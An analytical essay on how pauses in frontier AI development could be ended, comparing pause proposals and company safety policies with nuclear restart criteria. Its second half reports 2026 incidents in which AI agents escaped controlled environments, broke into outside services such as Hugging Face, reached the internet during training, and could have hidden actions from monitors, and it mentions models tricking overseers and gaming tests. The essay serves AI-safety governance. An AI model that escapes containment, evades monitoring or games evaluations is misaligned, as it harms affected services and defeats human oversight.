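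### Five steps, with the last unfinished

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a pause that would begin only when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for capabilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone make a biological weapon.
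2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to any that are already available, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure from the company, a public announcement or a third party, and pause similar work.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft and investigates why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer and adds controls, such as releasing it to a few users at first.
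5. Developers resume once they have reached "certain safety thresholds".

Alaga and Schuett left the thresholds for stopping and restarting to later research, calling them "two sides of the same coin". They suggested that the restart threshold could be stricter than the stopping threshold, so a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the one it had failed.

An invented example shows why that makes sense. Suppose a model fails a test if it completes 50 or more of 100 dangerous tasks, and a model that completes half of them on average has just failed. If the developer changes nothing and reruns the test, the model has a 46% chance of scoring below 50, assuming the tasks are independent. If restarting requires a score of 40 or lower, the chance of passing falls to about 3%. But a developer who could repeat the test ten times would have about a one-in-four chance of passing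 at least once. The rule would therefore have to limit the number of attempts or count all the results, much as the NRC staff told Salem to reject any trip attachment that failed even once.

In the fifth step, Alaga and Schuett left open how well developers must understand a dangerous capability and which precautions are adequate, as well as the numbers. They expected whoever made the decision to weigh technical, social and organisational factors case by case, and to need some discretion.

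It is also unclear when the other developers may restart. A company whose own models have never failed a test would have to stop because a rival's model did. It could be allowed to resume once the rival had fixed its model, but then a slow or careless rival could keep the whole industry idle. If the company only had to pass a stricter test of its own models, it could resume while the cause of the rival's failure was still unknown. Alaga and Schuett expected the other developers to want to restart first.

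The investigation could also fail. The paper acknowledges that existing techniques may not make a model safe and that developers may need a fundamentally different approach. It sets no deadline for the pause to lapse or for the developer to abandon the model, so the pause continues by default.

The paper does give four options for the judge.

| Version of the scheme | Who decides when to resume | Who enforces the pause |
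|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer | Nobody, though the public may apply pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The developers together | The other developers, through contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator, on the auditor's recommendation | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett considered the mutual auditor especially promising because it seemed useful and achievable. They liked voluntary pausing least. A collective decision by the developers could break antitrust law, and a developer bound by a contract could pay the penalty and carry on.

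### Slower, with no restart

By 2026 the most prominent proposals were for a slowdown. In late July, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague".

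The letter has no restart condition, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Its signatories wanted "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Those purposes could become restart conditions if someone defined how much security or oversight would be enough.

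Dean Ball, one of the signatories, wrote that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes another commentator who had "no idea" how to measure such a speed limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in a more workable way, as controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. Each level would then have its own starting date and need its own criterion.

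In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued that companies should take adequate time to align their models (make them reliably do what people intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

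This makes the evaluators judges but gives them no measure of how much time is adequate. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, explained that evaluators working inside a company could check whether it followed its stated practices. They could do that well and still not know whether the practices were strict enough. For example, an evaluator might confirm that a company had run all its safety tests, even if the tests were too easy.

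| Text | What someone must show | Who judges | Default outcome | Staged return | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Six months have passed, and ideally audited safety protocols exist | Outside experts audit the protocols, but nobody ends the pause | Unclear after six months | None | Goal, loosely tied to the restart |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | The model meets safety thresholds, still undefined | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Pause continues | Limited release of the model | Goal, with a choice of judges |
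| PauseAI | Broad consensus on safe development, or provable safety | Unspecified | Pause continues | Approval of individual training runs | Goal |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Scientific consensus and strong public support | Unspecified | Ban continues | None | Goal |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Presumably the member states | Limits continue | Safe existing applications never stop | Goal |
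| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Work continues | Not applicable | No condition |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies have taken adequate time over safety | Outside evaluators | Work continues at a slower pace | Not applicable | Goal for each model, none for ending the slowdown |

Six of the seven texts contain a goal of some kind, and the seventh does not ask for a pause. These texts support the claim that pause proposals rarely specify restart conditions only if a condition must include a test of whether the goal has been met.

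### Two opposite defaults in one plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for US legislation. The first three cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two contain something like restart rules.

Under the fourth principle, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile commentary on the essay, says a qualified agency could extend the legal waiting period. If the agency did nothing, the wait would expire without the company having to show that it had learned anything about the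 model.

Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The comparison suits a slowdown because operators use control rods to regulate a running reactor as well as to shut it down. But they adjust the rods according to instrument readings, whereas a fixed wait lasts as long for a harmless model as for a dangerous one unless the agency intervenes.

By contrast, the fifth principle would let the authorities block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. The implied restart criterion is that the safeguards have caught up. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to specifying what would be measured and who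 would judge the result, though Amodei described the whole plan as "an early outline".

Much would depend on how lawmakers worded the limits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but pointed to a bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted in October. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the bill would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. An official could perhaps show that a model's safeguards were inadequate long before anyone could show that a catastrophe was imminent.

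The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Anyone could check whether the regulations existed, but Congress could meet the condition with weak ones. The 2014 funding pause for virus research had the same problem.

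Some policy researchers would redirect AI research instead of stopping it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers were not certain that the benefits of even this policy would outweigh its drawbacks. The policy would need a rule for when developers could move the resources back.

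### The policies companies write for themselves

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a simple restart criterion. If tests showed a model was too risky, the company would not release it until it had sufficient safeguards in place, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic also pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

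Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Whether it pauses therefore depends partly on how close its nearest rival is, which has no bearing on whether its model is safe. A power company, by contrast, could not use competition from other suppliers to justify running a damaged reactor.

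The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development as well. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

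Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets critical capability levels for dangers such as cyberattacks. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case before releasing the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. An internal body judges whether the argument is good enough.

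These policies are closer to a test than most of the pause proposals, because staff can compare a model's results with a written capability level and someone is responsible for deciding. But the capability level determines only when the company needs safeguards. Employees of the company that wants to proceed must still judge whether those safeguards are adequate. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off risk assessments before more powerful training runs, according to Freedom Bunker.

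US nuclear companies also authorise their own ordinary restarts, but the NRC reviews their procedures and can order a plant to stay shut.

### Whether anyone could meet the condition during a pause

A goal such as scientific consensus is useful only if scientists can make progress towards it while development is paused. Amodei thought the 2023 letter made little sense because nobody could explain what laboratories would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He thought studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

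By September 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers could use a pause to study existing systems, and the argument against stopping in 2023 does not apply now. He opposes a full pause for other reasons, including the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

Research on existing models might still not show how more capable ones will behave. PauseAI proposes approving certain training runs during the pause if developers can assure their safety, so that researchers can learn from larger systems. This is circular because developers would need to train a new model to learn how to make such models safe, but could not train it until they had shown it was safe. The problem is less severe if each approved model is only slightly more capable than the last, because evidence from one can support the case for the next.

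Lifting the pause in small steps would also help. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher quoted by PauseAI, warned that chips would keep improving during a pause. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. Lifting the pause all at once would let developers use the whole gain immediately and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

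PauseAI would pause the relevant hardware improvements too, and keep the pause in place until people knew how to build safe AI. Regulators could also raise the limit gradually. If they doubled the largest permitted training run every six months, a 16-fold increase would take two years, and they could stop again if they found something alarming in an early model. NYSE Arca's auction collars similarly make a large change in a share's price happen in steps.

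### Writing the conditions in advance

PauseAI proposes to set out beforehand when development should resume and to limit the pause to the largest general models. These proposals respond to a concern of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned early about advanced AI. He worries that public alarm could grow until all AI development became taboo, and that people would then lose its benefits, including any help it could give against other threats to humanity.

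A condition for ending a pause works only if someone can meet it. If nobody can ever prove that a powerful AI system is safe, a pause until AI is provably safe is a permanent ban. But a written condition at least lets people see this before they agree to the pause, and ask for a different condition.

A written condition can also prevent an early restart. Companies lose money while they wait, and without an agreed standard they can argue that whatever they have learned so far is enough. PauseAI accepts that a pause with a fixed end date might give less careful companies time to catch up. It argues that a pause tied to safety would avoid this, because those companies also could not resume until they knew how to build safe AI.

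Developers might also find an objective condition easier to accept, because they would have a much better idea of what they were agreeing to than if a pause lasted until someone else felt reassured. A pause could cost them billions of dollars, and Alaga and Schuett thought developers might let an auditor make the decision only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were sufficiently objective and their main competitors took part.

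The main objection is that the science is too immature to support a good test. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that judging models case by case would fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. A numerical threshold chosen today could look rigorous but be based on the wrong measure.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended rough early commitments by comparing them to the first version of a software product. Companies could adopt them, notice problems and fix them, whereas mature research on the risks might take decades. He suggested that critics pay less attention to gaps in the justification and more to how often companies revise their commitments and whether they eventually resolve the open questions.

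Anthropic's record shows the risk in that approach. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests that would give early warning of it, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. By then its policy had general capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The change may have been an improvement, but Anthropic was free to rewrite a condition it was supposed to meet.

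A provisional test can start strict and relax as evidence comes in, as the biologists at Asilomar planned in 1975. It would be more credible if someone other than the paused company had to approve any relaxation. Immature science is a reason to wait before setting the passing score, but a proposal can still say who will judge the results and what happens if no decision is made.

Gaming is harder to deal with. Alaga and Schuett warned that developers could, intentionally or not, run their evaluations in a way that kept their models below the danger threshold. They cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find difficult to game. He noted that Anthropic had already written one safety framework to comply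 with a California law while keeping its own policy.

Independent auditors could make it harder for developers to game a test by using varied tests that developers had not seen. But a model might also game the test. Common Dreams reports that industry employees fear the newest models are learning to "trick" their human overseers. A model's good score therefore needs more supporting evidence than a circuit breaker's, because a circuit breaker cannot recognise a test and behave better during it.

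Westover and Sheffield also feared that a weak test would be worse than none. They thought Amodei's plan could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi saw no explanation of how the company would recognise that point.

Without a test, though, a company can resume on the strength of its own assurances. A published test gives critics something specific to challenge, and a company would find it harder to explain away a failed test than a private doubt. Under Amodei's plan, a company that passed would remain liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, which would limit the value of passing. That liability would matter less if the damage exceeded what the company could pay.

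## How AI developers ended their own pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of the work on its most capable models three times in 2026. Anthropic paused some tests and training that summer and later postponed training its next model. Each company set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them.

### Replaying past failures

In its first pause, OpenAI suspended access to a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model had sometimes got around restrictions on what it was allowed to do, which OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company restored access.

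OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole series of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the misses to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

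Replaying a failure tests a repair directly, much as Salem's engineers sent a signal through the protection system to time the repaired breakers. But a small replay leaves a lot of doubt. A monitor that misses one serious case in seven would still have about a 5% chance of missing none in a hypothetical replay of 20 independent cases. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay could not show how well they would work against a new kind of failure.

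Some of the misses may have been minor only by luck. One was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. Similarly, Salem's first breaker failure did no harm because an operator happened to trip the reactor by hand at almost the same moment.

Restart decisions also arise within individual sessions. When the monitor pauses a session, the employee using the model can review what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. That employee knows the task best but also wants it finished. Sequoyah's shift engineer, who could restart the reactor after a trip on their own shift, was in much the same position.

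### The summer pause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes these steps and the new requirements.

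OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code. It designed its new network controls so that an attacker who compromised one part of the system could not reach the internet through that part alone. It also extended its monitoring. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

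The work came back in stages.

| Work at OpenAI | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Research jobs that run code or use internet tools | One by one, after individual review |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| Jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next model, that fell short of the new security rules | After moving to stricter environments, with many still paused on 18 August |
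| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the stricter environments first. This order was sensible because those jobs could produce evidence about whether the others should resume.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was holding back its largest run while it used smaller-scale training and tests to study model behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but gives no threshold for the evidence of alignment.

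The alignment results in that post are for Astra, but the large run was for future versions of it. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a later version might not keep it. Before the end of September, OpenAI dropped plans to release Astra's successor because it had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Brazilian article *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026).

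### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, before restarting.

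The first condition has a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI could have met the second by running the tests, whatever the results. The company set an even looser condition in a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place.

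OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents escaped in several ways, exposing previously unknown faults in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had set up its own services. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* reports that OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training on 1 October.

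OpenAI said its tests had revealed no easy way for an agent to get online without the monitors detecting it. That does not rule out a difficult route, or one that the monitors would detect. Relying on the monitors is reasonable only if someone stops the agent soon after an alert. OpenAI had expected the run on 20 September to stop automatically. It did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

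OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already correctly penalised the behaviour. The company therefore did not have to show that more training would fix the behaviour.

OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the day of the incident. The Associated Press reported that the decision to halt development came on 25 September, so work outside the affected run may have stopped for only about six days. Outsiders did not get the technical evidence until 23 October, 22 days after training resumed, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, its account of the new containment and the red-teaming.

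### What METR and Redwood checked

The day before that post, two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published a summary of their review of OpenAI's monitoring. Each had sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort on company devices.

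METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified those fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports.

The review could not have confirmed the September repairs either, because it ended almost six weeks before the incident and assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. It still matters to the restart because OpenAI's argument for resuming relied partly on its monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had no right to independently disclose anything it removed.

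### The September restart judged by the reactor criteria

Judged by the NRC staff's four criteria for an ordinary reactor restart, the September restart would have had mixed results.

| Reactor criterion | Result | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers know the root cause and the sequence of events | Partly met | OpenAI published a detailed sequence and identified the gap, but this only partly explains why the agent behaved as it did |
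| The operator has taken near-term action to correct the cause | Met, on OpenAI's account | The company added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, and gave up on the model |
| The major safety systems responded within specified limits | Partly met | The monitors raised an alert, but the automatic stop failed |
| The review has revealed no potential safety concern | Not shown | Agents had also escaped in July, and the red-teaming found more weaknesses |

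The root cause is the hardest of these to judge. The gap in the network restrictions let the agent reach the internet, and closing it prevents a repeat by the same route. But the gap does not explain why the agent looked for a route when its training penalised that behaviour. Abandoning the model does not rule out the same tendency in others that OpenAI trains in a similar way.

OpenAI's August rules set a time limit for the third criterion. If the September alert had the highest priority, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alarm was false. They took about five times as long. OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before the restart, as a plant would repair a stuck breaker.

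The NRC's guidelines have no equivalent of "partly met", so the third criterion alone would have sent September's restart to an independent committee. The committee could still have approved it, especially since OpenAI described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones.

The comparison with reactors is also limited because reactor reviewers can check each reading against the plant's safety analysis, while a new model has no approved description of normal behaviour and keeps changing as it trains. Reviewers can recognise a breach of an explicit rule, such as a ban on internet access, but they have much less basis for judging odd behaviour that no rule forbids. During OpenAI's replay, for example, the long-running model explored other machines under its user's account without a good reason. Staff had to judge how serious that was without any equivalent of a normal pressure range.

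### Safety cases as a condition for training

The run that OpenAI stopped in September already had a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind prepares before releasing some models. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, so the safety case no longer supported the run. The second seems to have held, since the monitors raised an alert, but neither assumption covered how quickly the run would stop after an alert.

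By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A central service called Control Room can cut off individual jobs:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its software requests an ID from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, the system running the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
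3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room records it as terminated and refuses its later requests.
4. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to the models.

The default is therefore to stop. After an instruction to end a job, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. Those 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to stop, so Control Room alone would not have shortened the time people spent deciding in September.

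A safety case can serve as a restart criterion if the company must correct the argument before the run resumes. For the September run, the company would have had to explain in a new case why the network restrictions were now reliable, or why the run would be safe even if they failed. The new case's value would depend on how sceptically the approver read it, because someone who wanted the run to continue could replace the failed assumption with another that nobody had tested.

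Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticised how researchers build safety cases for frontier AI. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start developing a system and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that published work on frontier AI mostly starts at the end of development, with the argument that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and would not accept a successful test flight as sufficient.

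Feakins and colleagues also object to a published example that puts evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument to connect them. A training safety case would have the same flaw if its only support for the claim that an agent cannot reach the internet were a list of blocked connections. It would also need an argument that the list covers every connection the agent might try.

They also object to splitting a safety case into separate parts, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's rule could have a similar weakness if staff assess each job separately. The company's red-teaming agents found ways to communicate across the boundaries between isolated tasks, so two jobs that each looked safe might be unsafe together.

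Greenblatt, another critic the paper discusses, thinks developers should collect evidence instead of building safety cases. Safety engineers reply that building a good case involves collecting evidence as the work proceeds. A poor case becomes what they call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. OpenAI's September case was useful in at least one way, because its written assumptions made it easy to see which one had failed. It would have been more useful if testing had disproved that assumption before an agent did.

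### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also paused some work during the summer. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's next pause did not follow an incident. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it then had. He wrote that it had therefore delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.

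Anthropic's delay was still in force on 3 December. The company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). It has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and held back the public release of others. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for only some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

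Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Like the repair backlog at Peach Bottom, that figure doesn't show whether the most serious faults have been fixed. Other steps are easier to connect to the stated aim. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make them harder to steal. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following.

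The delay made headlines on 30 November with Lotz's (2026) *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October. The blogger believes the delay is real, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

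Amodei can answer part of this criticism, since Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If the company lets them, they could confirm the planned and actual start dates of pretraining. To judge whether Anthropic is right to start in January, they would also need to know exactly what the higher standard requires.

### Should developers judge their own restarts?

The strongest argument for letting developers decide when to end a pause is speed. OpenAI went through its paused jobs one by one, which an outside body could not have done without first learning what each job did. For the September tests, OpenAI could use its strongest models and staff who knew how the research systems fitted together. The METR and Redwood review took three weeks, longer than the whole September pause.

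OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitored. A company interested only in resuming quickly would probably not have held its largest run until 28 August or given up on the model from the September incident.

But OpenAI loses time and money while its models are idle, whereas other people bear the risks of running them. The July break-in harmed Hugging Face and other services, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer may also fear losing ground to competitors during a pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

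OpenAI seems to have been too confident in its defences when it restarted its largest run on 28 August under stricter requirements. Twenty-three days later, an agent in one of its training runs reached the internet. The company had aimed in August for network controls that did not depend on a single point of protection, but in September one gap was enough for the agent to get through, and OpenAI added the two independent blocks only afterwards. An outside reviewer might have missed the same gap, and the incident does not prove that OpenAI restarted early to save money.

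Outsiders with less expertise than the company can still improve a restart decision, because they can often find gaps in a written argument without knowing every detail of the system. Two researchers found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. Similarly, the NRC team at Salem uncovered the first breaker failure by asking questions. Redwood Research has also offered to review companies' safety evidence, and cites METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as an example.

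AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, but a narrower check might be enough for a restart. An evaluator could watch staff repeat the test that failed, confirm that the new blocks work and time how long the run takes to stop. That should take days at most, since the company would already have done the repairs. The check would independently confirm the two facts on which the September restart most depended, though it would not settle whether the model was safe.

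Competitive pressure is harder for an evaluator to remove. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. According to Exame, they would agree in advance how to measure capability and what a company must demonstrate before going further. For example, a company might have to show that it has an alternative to the current practice of reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

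Under such an agreement, a company could wait without falling behind others that had signed, and could not lower the standard on its own. But the companies would need a metric that works for all of them. One of Pachocki's suggestions is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Each company tests its models on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing the score it received after pretraining, so he wants to combine several metrics.
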